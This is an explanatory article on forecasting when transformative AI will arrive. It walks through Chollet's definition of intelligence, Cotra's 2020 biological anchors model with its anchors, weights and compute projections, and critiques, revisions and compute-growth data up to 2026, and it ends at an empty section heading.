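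Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, the amount of experience it needed and how much the new situations differ from those it has met. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) expresses this as the ratio of learning speed to the experience, knowledge and built-in structure the system needed. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 100 hands and the other after 100,000. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this definition. If the slower program later beats every human player, it will have surpassed people in skill while still learning much less efficiently than they do, so the two measures would give different dates for when AI surpasses humans.

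The formal version separates the learner from what it produces. During training, the learner writes a program for the task, receives feedback on the program's answers and writes an improved one. The final program then runs in new situations without further help from the learner. For a game-playing AI, the learner is the training algorithm and the program is the finished network. Chollet considers such a program no more intelligent than a piece of paper with a proof written on it.

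A fair comparison on these terms requires people and machines to start with similar knowledge. Chollet proposed tests that assume only what psychologists think people are born with, such as a sense of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The puzzles in his own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), follow this principle and avoid language and school knowledge, which some test-takers would have practised far more than others.

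Learning efficiency still depends on which tasks a tester includes. Chollet rejected Legg and Hutter's attempt at an absolute scale, and wrote that the value of one range of tasks over another is entirely subjective. He chose the tasks that people face, because human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest computer methods at finding the longest route.

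Critics have accepted that learning efficiency is a sign of intelligence, but not that it is the whole of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes this position, while *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Legg and Hutter raised an older problem when they asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may learn faster but can do much less. Chollet himself accepts that skill is the right measure when people want a system only for a fixed task. For example, a hospital buying software to read X-rays has little reason to ask how many images the software was trained on, as long as future X-rays resemble current ones.

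## The biological anchors report of 2020

Forecasts based on the brain's processing speed estimated when a human-level system could be run, but not when one could be trained. To fill this gap, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. The report grew out of conversations with her technical advisers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, but the conclusions were her own. She released it as a four-part draft and asked readers not to share its graphs widely while she was revising it. Astral Codex Ten calls it the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s, though the blog no longer considers its headline date plausible.

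According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked Cotra when human-level AI would arrive, but she chose to forecast transformative AI instead. A model trained in 2020 would have counted as transformative if it raised economic growth from about 3 per cent a year to about 30 per cent, a rate at which the economy doubles in under three years. She thought this would take a model that could either replace workers across much of the economy or do the hardest parts of science and engineering, and so speed up other powerful technologies.

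Her model compares how much computation training requires with how much a developer can afford. She expressed the requirement as a probability distribution, assuming that researchers would use the algorithms of 2020 and have two to five years to design the system. Most of her work went into this distribution, which also accounts for most of the uncertainty.

### A lifetime of learning and the whole of evolution

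Two of the anchors take only a few multiplications. A person grows from a baby to an adult at peak productivity in about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds. Cotra took 10^15 FLOP/s as her central estimate of the brain's speed, drawing on Carlsmith's study, so a lifetime of learning comes to

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

This is only ten times the computation DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. That training cost about $1 million, so if machines learned as efficiently as children, a company could have bought the necessary computation for about $10 million.

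Cotra expected machines to need far more computation than the anchor, and set the median at 1,000 times as much, or 10^27 FLOP. Existing models already needed much more data than a person sees. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, was trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read. Babies may also be born with a rough grasp of how objects move or how language works, which a machine would have to learn. She called the factor of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary.

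The evolution anchor is the computation done by every animal's nervous system since the first neurons appeared, about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Most of those animals were tiny, so Cotra used a nematode worm as the average. She assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that each nervous system performed 10^4 FLOP/s, which gives

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

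She thought researchers could improve on natural selection, for example with smaller populations and clearer tests of the skills they wanted. By her figures, training AlphaStar took less computation than animals' brains performed in one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do much more than the first jellyfish-like creatures. She still kept the median at 10^41, partly because her calculation might have left something out, such as the chemistry inside the earliest animals.

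*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) lists proposals for this anchor as high as 10^60 FLOP, which would cover simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules, and suggests about 2 × 10^40 FLOP itself.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra relied most on estimates for a neural network that does about as much computation as a brain. The derivation has four steps.

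She first estimated the speed of the finished model by raising her estimate for the brain tenfold, to 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the processing that corresponds to one second of a person's experience, which for a language model is about three or four words of text. She needed some adjustment, as Rohin Shah explains in his summary in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), because the brain's speed is the same whenever someone estimates it. A forecaster who used it directly would have got the same answer in 1980 as in 2020, despite forty years of better algorithms.

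Cotra judged that the adjustment should be a factor of ten, with wide uncertainty in both directions. Christiano had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. But a transformative model would not need all the skills that helped human ancestors survive.

The next step gives the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In typical networks each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 operations every time the network runs. Cotra expected a transformative model to run between 0.1 and 10 times per second. Ten runs per second would match the reactions of a fighter pilot, and a few per second would be enough to read or speak at human speed, at one word per run. Together these ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second. She favoured higher values, because a model with fewer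 parameters needs less data, and used about 30:

10^16 FLOP per second / 30 ≈ 3 × 10^14 parameters.

This is slightly below the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3.

Larger models need more training data. Cotra assumed that the number of data points is K × P^α, where P is the number of parameters and K and α are constants that researchers estimate from past training runs. If a model becomes 1,000 times larger, it needs about 13 times as much data when α is 0.37, 250 times as much when α is 0.8, and 15,000 times as much when α is 1.39. Shah reports that one study of language models supported 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure, and that another study, covering several kinds of task, supported 1.39. Many theoretical results suggested 1. Cotra gave more weight to the language-model study because its conditions were closer to those she had in mind, and chose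 a median of 0.8.

The last step multiplies these quantities together:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α,

where F is the model's FLOP per subjective second and H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in each data point. For a horizon of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, and Shah's figure of 10^13 data points, this gives

10^16 × 32,000 × 10^13 ≈ 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

Cotra's median for this horizon is 3 × 10^34, ten times Shah's figure. Shah suspects the two differ because she multiplied whole probability distributions while he multiplied their medians. Elsewhere in the report she uses K = 1,700, which with α = 0.8 would give about 2 × 10^35. Her median lies between that result and Shah's, and the gap between those two is small compared with the uncertainty about the horizon.

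Even with Shah's lower figure, the model would go through ten billion years of experience, so developers would have to run many copies at once or run the model much faster than real time.

### How long a model waits for feedback

Horizon length is how much experience a model must process before it gets feedback on its performance. It is about one subjective second for a model that predicts the next word, but might be several subjective years for a model that learns by proving theorems or writing novels, if a person judges only the finished work. Each horizon produces only one data point, so training with a horizon 1,000 times longer takes about 1,000 times as much computation.

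Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty and considered values from one second to several years plausible. She split the range into three parts and gave every factor of ten within each part the same probability.

- The short horizon runs from 1 second to 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds. The median training requirement is 10^31 FLOP.
- The medium horizon runs from 17 minutes to 12 days, with a median of 8.8 hours. The requirement is 3 × 10^34 FLOP.
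- The long horizon runs from 12 days to 32 years, with a median of about one year. The requirement is 10^38 FLOP.

Her argument for long horizons began with the premise that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person, the quality that Chollet equated with intelligence. Standard training methods were much less efficient and had not improved dramatically in decades, so researchers would probably have to train a model to be good at learning, which is called meta-learning. Natural selection did something similar with animals, over generations that lasted months or years. If it takes that long to tell which of two similar models learns better, each data point could also span months or years.

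Meta-learning had achieved little by 2020, and Cotra used the formula to show that cost might be the reason. She considered a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, with a horizon of one hour. She assumed it would need to be between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with about 3 billion parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. Training it would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $200 million, so it was unsurprising that nobody had done it. This explanation means that the failures of 2020 do not count against the theory, but it also implies a prediction that developers could test once they could afford models of that size.

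A long task might also not need a long horizon, for several reasons. People can reward a step before its consequences arrive, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing her teeth. A model could learn short steps of reasoning and then chain them together to make a decision that takes months. Some skills learned on short tasks may extend to longer ones without extra training, as the rules for adding small numbers also work for large ones. OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2, trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes. Its quick tactics made up for its mediocre strategy over the whole game.

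Most real jobs mix short and long skills, so Cotra also tried averaging over them. In one version, a fraction q of the training data goes to skills that take one second. The same fraction of what remains goes to skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to about 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Since the training compute required is proportional to the horizon, lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 multiplies it by about 150,000.

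### The genome as a smaller blueprint

The genome anchor assumes a long horizon but far fewer parameters. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes and guides the growth of a brain with more than 10^14 synapses. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a model that had about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, ran as fast as in the neural-network estimates and had a horizon of between 1 and 32 years. The median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which is less than the median for the medium-horizon neural-network estimate, even though each data point lasts thousands of times longer.

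She doubted that researchers could soon design such a model, because each parameter would have to be used in millions of operations per second, compared with a few dozen in ordinary networks. She found it more plausible that the genome indicates how many long lessons an ordinary network would need, and that short lessons, which take less compute, would supply the rest of its training.

There was some evidence against even that version. Mice and people have genomes of almost the same size, so the same method puts the cost of a mouse-like model that learns video games at a little over $2 million, a hundredth of the earlier figure, but nobody had produced one despite various attempts. Shah dropped this anchor from his own version of the model because he did not expect a network built so differently to follow the same relationship between parameters and data.

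### The weights

Before combining the anchors, Cotra adjusted them to reflect that no one had yet trained transformative AI. If 10^23 FLOP were enough, some company would probably have done it by 2020. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below that level to zero and reduced the probability of requirements between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with smaller reductions towards the upper end. This removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10^28 FLOP. The short-horizon estimate lost about 10 per cent of its probability, and the others lost very little.

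She then gave each anchor a weight, her probability that it correctly described the cheapest way to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Main assumption | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Machines need about 1,000 times the computation of a person's first 32 years | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model can learn from feedback within minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
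| Genome | The parameter count is close to the genome's size in bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized model needs feedback over hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized model needs feedback over months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
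| None of these | The requirement is higher than the evolution anchor predicts | No estimate | 10% |

The report therefore has six anchors, or four if the three neural-network estimates count as one. It gives the short horizon a weight of 20 per cent and the long horizon 15 per cent, though some summaries swap the two figures.

Cotra derived the weights from cumulative probabilities. She regarded the long horizon as a cautious default because it extends existing methods to a brain-sized model without any shortcuts. She gave an 80 per cent chance that this much computation or less would be enough, and could see how someone might put that chance at one third, but not much lower. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected shortcuts to reduce the wait for feedback from months to hours or days. She thought a 25 per cent weight on "none of these" was defensible, but could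 not see how anyone would defend 50 per cent.

### What developers could afford

Shah describes the three forecasts that turn this requirement into dates. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, better algorithms had halved the computation needed for a given result every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress on transformative AI because researchers had not been trying to reduce the computation that task required. She assumed the requirement would halve every two to three years, up to a total reduction by a factor of between 10 and 100,000.

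For hardware, she expected the computation that a dollar buys to double every 2.5 years, with a maximum gain of about two millionfold by 2100. She considered the maximum very uncertain.

Her forecast for spending rose fastest at first. She expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025 and that cost to double every two years, reaching the low hundreds of billions by 2040. She based a ceiling on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, from which she inferred that a government could spend 0.75 per cent of GDP each year for about four years. She raised this to 1 per cent for five years because transformative AI would probably be worth more than those projects. If the whole project costs five times as much as its final training run, that run can cost up to 1 per cent of one year's GDP in the largest economy.

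The table below applies these rates to three years. It starts from 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, assumes that better algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years, and bases the spending limit on an economy of $21 trillion in 2020 that grows 3 per cent a year.

| | 2025 | 2036 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | 8 × 10^18 | 4 × 10^20 |
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion | $45 billion | $500 billion |
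| Affordable training compute (FLOP) | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^32 |
| Gain from better algorithms since 2020 | 4 times | 80 times | 4,000 times |
| Effective compute (FLOP with 2020 algorithms) | 2 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^31 | 8 × 10^35 |

Cotra let the trends level off gradually, so the constant rates in this table are too fast for the later years, but the calculation still shows how her model works. By 2036, a developer can afford slightly more than the short-horizon median but only a thousandth of the medium-horizon median. By 2050, the developer can also afford the medium-horizon median, but the long-horizon median still costs about a hundred times too much.

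The model finds a probability for each year by checking how much of each anchor's distribution has become affordable. In symbols,

P(year) = Σ w × P(requirement ≤ effective compute in that year), summed over the six anchors,

where w is the anchor's weight. Suppose half of the short-horizon distribution is affordable in a given year. That anchor then contributes 0.20 × 0.5, or 10 percentage points, to the total. The 10 per cent for "none of these" never contributes, because Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if the requirement was above the evolution anchor. The total therefore cannot exceed 90 per cent before 2100.

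### The dates

The model gives a median of 2052, meaning an even chance that some developer will be able and willing to pay for the training run by then. Cotra's median for transformative AI itself is 2050. Accounts of the report include both dates because they refer to slightly different things.

Transformative AI could arrive some time after enough computation is available. Developers might lack suitable data or training environments, find that their models are unreliable, or have to stop because of regulation or a catastrophe. It could also arrive earlier if researchers find an approach that needs less computation, such as a collection of specialised systems, or if the trends do not level off as Cotra assumed they would. According to Shah, Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancelled out around the median, and rounded it from 2052 to 2050. She thought the model's probabilities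 were likely too high for the near future, when researchers would have had little time to find approaches that need less computation, and too low for later years.

*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the probabilities she gave under different assumptions.

| Probability of transformative AI by | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

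Her best-guess probability reaches 10 per cent in the early 2030s and 18 per cent by 2036. In 2025 a developer could still not afford even the median amount of computation for the lifetime anchor, which has a weight of only 5 per cent.

The same article quotes a third median from Karnofsky's rounded reading of the report, which gives about a 50 per cent chance by 2055. Sources also differ on the latest median that Cotra considered reasonable. Shah gives a range of 2040 to 2080, while *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* puts the conservative median at 2090.

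### Brains, bees and abilities

Cotra assumed that a suitably trained model with roughly the computation of a human brain could do what people do, or enough of it to transform the economy. The calculation includes no test of human ability, and the only direct evidence for the assumption available in 2020 came from much smaller brains.

If computation is a good guide to ability, a model that uses as much computation as an animal's brain should be about as capable as the animal. AlphaStar used about as much as a bee's brain, and Shah says Cotra found it reasonable to call it about as sophisticated as a bee. GPT-3 used somewhat more, and she found it reasonable to call it more sophisticated than a bee. Her framework generally predicted that the models of 2020 would be slightly more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and Cotra thought this was not obviously inconsistent with what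 people saw. This is a weak check because tasks as different as playing StarCraft and finding the way back to a hive are hard to compare.

An intern at Open Philanthropy then looked for a task that both could do, and chose learning to classify images from very few examples. The bees' results came from a 2004 experiment in a maze with three chambers. A bee saw a sample picture at the entrance to the second chamber, then flew on to choose among four pictures, one of which led to sugar water. The bees learned to pick the picture identical to the sample over three days, during which each collected about 80 rewards. The experimenters then offered different pictures from the same category as the sample, such as another landscape. The bees chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random guesses, although nobody had trained them to recognise categories.

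Image-classifying software reached the same accuracy with about a thousandth of the computation. If a transformative model had the same efficiency advantage over a human brain, Cotra's median would move from 2050 to 2035. The intern recommended moving it only to about 2045 because the estimates were so uncertain.

The comparison has problems in both directions. A bee also uses its eyes to judge distance and detect movement, while the software only classifies images. One reviewer therefore guessed that a transformative model would need a twentieth of the brain's computation rather than a thousandth. The bees may also have done badly because of their eyesight. The intern estimated that they saw each picture as if it were 20 by 20 pixels, and they made just as many mistakes when they only had to find an identical picture. The bees used more computation than the software but needed far fewer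 practice tasks to learn.

The ratio depends on the choice of task, as it did in Moravec's comparison with the retina, but the intern's task is at least close to the learning that Cotra thought essential.

The animal comparisons also treat capability as a single quantity, although Cotra knew that an AI's abilities might be uneven. Shah notes that her forecasts apply to a "balanced" model, one whose abilities have a similar profile to a person's. He adds that it will probably be easier and cheaper to build an "unbalanced" model that is superhuman at some things and worse than people at others but still transforms the economy. Cotra counted this as one reason to expect an earlier date and did not model it separately.

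### Averaging over hypotheses

The report's dates depend heavily on how it weights its anchors. With the constant rates used in the table of affordable compute, the short-horizon median becomes affordable in about 2035, the medium-horizon median in about 2044 and the long-horizon median in about 2058. Two forecasters who agree about chips, budgets and algorithms can therefore disagree by more than twenty years if they differ on how long a model must run before it gets feedback. Cotra found that intuitions about this were an important source of disagreement among the people she spoke to.

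David Roodman reviewed the report in April 2020. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* quotes his summary, in which his main criticism is of the report's "ecumenical" approach to combining estimates. If one method gives 10^31 FLOP and another gives 10^38, with equal uncertainty, Cotra's approach would keep both possibilities, so a requirement near either estimate could be much more likely than one in between. A standard Bayesian rule for combining two independent measurements of the same quantity would instead give a single, narrower distribution around 3 × 10^34, a value that neither method favoured.

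Keeping both possibilities makes sense if the anchors are rival theories and at most one is right, while the Bayesian rule makes sense if they are imperfect measurements of the same requirement. Cotra treated them as rival theories. This seems right for horizon length, because evidence that feedback within minutes is enough would make the long-horizon estimate irrelevant rather than slightly too high.

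Cotra's weights express how likely she thinks each theory is, so evidence can correct them. If a model trained with 10^30 FLOP and 2020 algorithms transformed the economy, there would be no reason to keep 10 per cent on the evolution anchor. The weights in a score that combines mathematics, memory and other abilities are different, because they express how much each ability matters, and no training run could show that they were wrong.

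## Objections, revisions and the record, 2020 to 2026

Some critics of Cotra's report doubted that the brain could help anyone predict when human-level AI would arrive, while others accepted the method but distrusted some of its numbers. By 2026, five years of data showed that she had greatly underestimated how fast effective compute would grow, but forecasters could not tell from the data whether her anchors were right.

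### Whether brains can date machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 dialogue. He argued that brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount a brain needs is almost no guide to the amount a machine needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody could have predicted when human-level AI would arrive by asking when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

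He also expected the first human-level AI to come from a method that nobody yet knew, in which case Cotra's figures for parameters and training data would not apply to it. Astral Codex Ten compares such a discovery to the one behind the aeroplane, which engineers could not build in 1900 but could by 1920.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky conceded that developers will almost certainly not follow the route whose cost Cotra estimated. He expected narrow systems to earn money first, attract investment and data, and take on broader work until some combination of them could automate much of science. He used Cotra's model to set limits on the date of transformative AI, because it leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter. He contrasted it with a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature and gives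 a best guess. He reasoned that once developers can afford an extravagantly expensive route to transformative AI, one of them will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence. He replied that the expensive route limits the date only if it works. He suspected that GPT-3's exact design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design would probably succeed, given decades of further innovation. Their disagreement fits into one line:

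P(transformative AI by a given year) ≥ P(the route works and developers can afford it by then).

Someone who is sure that developers can afford the route by 2060, and gives it a 50 per cent chance of working, must give transformative AI by that year at least a 50 per cent chance. They learn very little from the calculation if they give the route a 5 per cent chance of working, because the minimum is then only 5 per cent.

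The inequality also limits only how late the date can be, so it doesn't support Karnofsky's ceiling of 50 per cent for 2036, which he based on the number of uncertain things that would have to go right by then. That ceiling now looks too low. In February 2026 Astral Codex Ten described current opinion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and a median in the late 2020s implies a probability above 50 per cent by 2036.

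Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, finds that progress since 2020 has mostly come from more computation, as Cotra expected, and that no discovery on the scale of the aeroplane has occurred. The nearest thing was a jump in 2024, when developers began to let models do much more computation while answering a question. This makes Yudkowsky's guess about GPT-3's design hard to check, because developers did more than enlarge the design. Yudkowsky was more successful in arguing that the date should be earlier than Cotra's whether or not deep learning worked quickly. He reasoned that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

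Yudkowsky also noted that Cotra's median was exactly 30 years away, which fits Platt's Law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years in the future. Karnofsky answered that past forecasts fit the rule poorly, and that people who used the same report had reached medians from under 15 years to his own 40. He added that if transformative AI arrives around mid-century, "a few decades" will have been a good answer for the past few decades. In that case, a new forecast's resemblance to earlier ones would not count against it.

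### Inputs with little behind them

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model was mostly a restatement of one assumption, that computation would keep getting cheaper. If it does, developers can eventually afford however much computation is required, even enough to rerun evolution. Astral Codex Ten replied that every forecast rests on background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth, and that working out the date is still useful.

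Nostalgebraist's passing remark about another input, algorithmic progress, turned out to be more important. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on one study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who took image-recognition networks released between 2012 and 2019 and retrained each until it matched AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The best network of 2019 needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had. Her adviser Paul Christiano knew of an older survey of six fields, which suggested that the computation required halved every 13 to 36 months.

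Cotra assumed slower progress than the image-recognition study had found, partly because a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She warned that many readers would want to change her figures, and that some would reasonably expect faster progress than the study had found.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, objected that Ajeya Cotra had used single values for the rates at which chips and algorithms improved. He thought her model was overconfident because almost all its uncertainty was about how much compute training would require. For example, a required trillionfold increase in effective compute would take 40 years if effective compute doubled every year, 20 years if it quadrupled and 12 years if it grew tenfold. A forecaster who assumes quadrupling rules out a 12-year wait, while one who considers the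 three rates equally likely gives it a one-in-three chance.

Hobbhahn also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, although he had two more years of data. Alexander thinks a formal test of how much each input affects the forecast date might have exposed the problem in 2020.

A more suspicious explanation is that a better estimate of algorithmic progress would not have changed the forecast, because a modeller can adjust the other inputs until the date sounds reasonable. Yudkowsky hinted at this in the dialogue. Alexander came to doubt it after looking into the history, because Cotra had almost no other studies to choose from. But the suspicion is hard to rule out for any model with so many inputs that depend on judgement.

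### Revised inputs and revised dates

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She gave it a 15 per cent chance by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. Her estimate moved earlier because she had adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, thought it more likely that developers could train such a system with short horizons, and had seen the field advance surprisingly fast. The prospect of regulation and the enormous investment required moved it later. She attributed most of the change to further thought and conversation rather than to events, and none of her revisions simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress.

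Cotra has since shortened her timelines again, to a 25 per cent chance by 2028 and a 50 per cent chance by 2031 or 2032, though for a less demanding milestone. The 2020 model gave about 5 per cent by 2028 and 10 per cent by 2032.

Other forecasters' inputs moved the date in the opposite direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-range questions. Three of the questions covered the price of computation, the cost of the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of training on ImageNet. The institute put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and left her training requirements unchanged. The table uses figures from Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

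| Enough affordable compute for transformative AI by | Cotra's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| 2100 | 78% | 61% |

The superforecasters' inputs give a median of about 2080, thirty years later than Cotra's original median. But some of these inputs were already wrong by 2023. Hadshar compared them with Epoch AI's estimates of chip prices and the cost of the largest training run, and found the errors striking because the superforecasters had made their forecasts after Cotra and for an earlier date. The exercise also repeated the weakness in Cotra's figure for algorithms. The superforecasters predicted efficiency on ImageNet only to 2030, and the calculation extended that rate to 2100.

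The model's output was also far from the superforecasters' own forecasts. Their inputs imply a 35 per cent chance of enough compute for transformative AI by 2070. When surveyed directly, they gave transformative AI a 3.8 per cent chance of arriving by then, with arrival defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15 per cent. They gave a 13 per cent chance that AI could cheaply replace all human labour by 2070. Yet in the tournament their median date for "advanced AI" was 2060. That definition required a system to pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and learning a difficult Atari game within 100 hours of play.

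Some of these differences come from the definitions, since a program could pass four tests without making the economy double every five years. The wording of the question also mattered, even when the event was nearly the same. About 26 per cent of the superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, while about 38 per cent agreed that it would arrive within the next 50 years.

### Spreading the threshold over many tasks

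Cotra's model has a single threshold at which a developer can afford transformative AI. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson instead estimated how much effective compute AI would need to do increasing shares of the economy's mental work, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. His best guess was that AI able to do all of these tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 per cent of them, which in turn would need 100 times as much as AI able to do 1 per cent.

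In Davidson's model, an AI can do a task if an organisation could profitably put it to work on that task within a year of making this a priority. AI that can do some tasks helps researchers improve chips and algorithms, which brings the remaining tasks closer and greatly speeds up the last stage. In Davidson's original settings, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, a rate at which it takes ten years to grow 10,000-fold. But he expected the step from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks to take only about three years, because AI would be doing part of the research and investors would be spending far more.

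The feedback also means that a smaller gap between 20 and 100 per cent delays full automation if the requirement for doing every task stays the same. AI reaches 20 per cent later, so it has less time to help with the research.

Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's additions moved the median from 2053 to 2043. His model is closer than Cotra's to the actual course of AI because abilities arrive at different times, the first ones years before the last. But it still ranks all tasks in a single order, by how much effective compute they need. In the model, two systems with the same effective compute can always do the same tasks, so it cannot represent one system that is very good at mathematics and very bad at office work and another with the opposite profile.

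Davidson also left out the profits that lead companies to invest. GATE, a model Epoch AI released in 2025, includes them. In GATE, AI earns money by automating work, and investors spend some of it on factories that make more chips. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thought it represented this process better than earlier work. But he found it unclear how GATE handled some of the hardest questions, such as how quickly software research runs into diminishing returns and how much better AI becomes at research as developers train it with more compute. The forecast date depends heavily on both, because they determine whether AI research speeds itself up or stalls.

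### Replacing the brain with a test of text

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI removed the brain from the calculation in their "direct approach", published in 2023. It starts from the fact that a language model's predictions of the next word improve steadily as developers add training compute. As the predictions approach the best possible ones, a judge has to read more of the model's text before she can tell that no person wrote it. If she cannot tell after reading a whole scientific paper, the model can presumably do the work of writing one.

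The forecaster chooses a length of text that would be enough for transformative work and finds the training compute at which the judge needs more text than that. In simplified form,

text the judge needs = s × c / d,

where d is the average evidence per word that a machine wrote the text, c is the evidence needed for a confident verdict, and s is how many times more text a human judge needs than a perfect one. More training compute makes d smaller.

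Nobody has reliable data on s. Epoch AI polled its own staff and used a median of 53.1, with a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. It calls s perhaps the most subjective input in the model. If d halves whenever training compute rises a hundredfold, raising s from 9.84 to 290 removes the need for almost five halvings, which cuts the required compute by nearly ten orders of magnitude. By comparison, Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart.

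Barnett and Besiroglu regarded their result as a soft upper limit on the training compute needed for transformative AI. A model that writes like a person for hundreds of pages has to copy human habits that don't affect the quality of its work, so a less faithful imitator might be just as useful. Like Cotra, they adjusted their distribution because the largest training runs of the time, at about 10^25 FLOP, had not produced transformative AI.

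The direct approach compares the machine with people, which makes it more like the forecasts that replaced biological anchors. But it tests how well the machine imitates people, and transformative AI may depend most on a machine's ability to do things that no person has written down.

### How fast effective compute grew

In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model, using Epoch AI's measurements of compute growth and algorithmic progress. In February 2026 Astral Codex Ten applied most of his findings to Cotra's report. According to the blog, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times. Each year developers used about 3.6 times as much physical compute, and better algorithms made that compute about 3.0 times as efficient.

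According to the blog, Cotra and Davidson were fairly accurate on spending and chip prices, although they left out the lengthening of training runs. Their main error was to expect algorithms to improve by 30 per cent a year rather than 200 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for about three quarters of the difference between 3.6 and 10.7.

Crox's own comparison makes their forecasts of physical compute look less accurate. He puts the growth in Davidson's original settings at 2.5 times a year and the actual growth at about 12 times, so algorithms account for only about half of the shortfall. The expected rate also depends on the years it covers. Because Cotra expected spending to rise fastest at first, her forecast of effective compute grows about sevenfold a year from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to 2 × 10^27 in 2025, and then about 2.5 times a year. A single figure such as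 3.6 averages over both periods.

Her decision to assume slower progress than the image-recognition study showed accounts for only a small part of her error about algorithmic progress. The study's halving time of 16 months equals a 1.7-fold improvement per year, still far below 3.0. Astral Codex Ten attributes the rest of the error to the choice of task. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones. The study's task, matching a network from 2012, was easy by 2019, whereas developers build each year's leading models to do things no earlier model could.

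The newer figure also has problems. Epoch AI says that new training techniques and better data cut the cost of developing a model to about a third each year. Crox points out that some improvements work for only one family of models, so a developer has to find them again for the next. Others, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help large models more than small ones, so no single multiplier describes them. Even if algorithms improved only twofold a year, effective compute would have grown about sevenfold a year, almost double the expected rate.

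### How far each input moves the date

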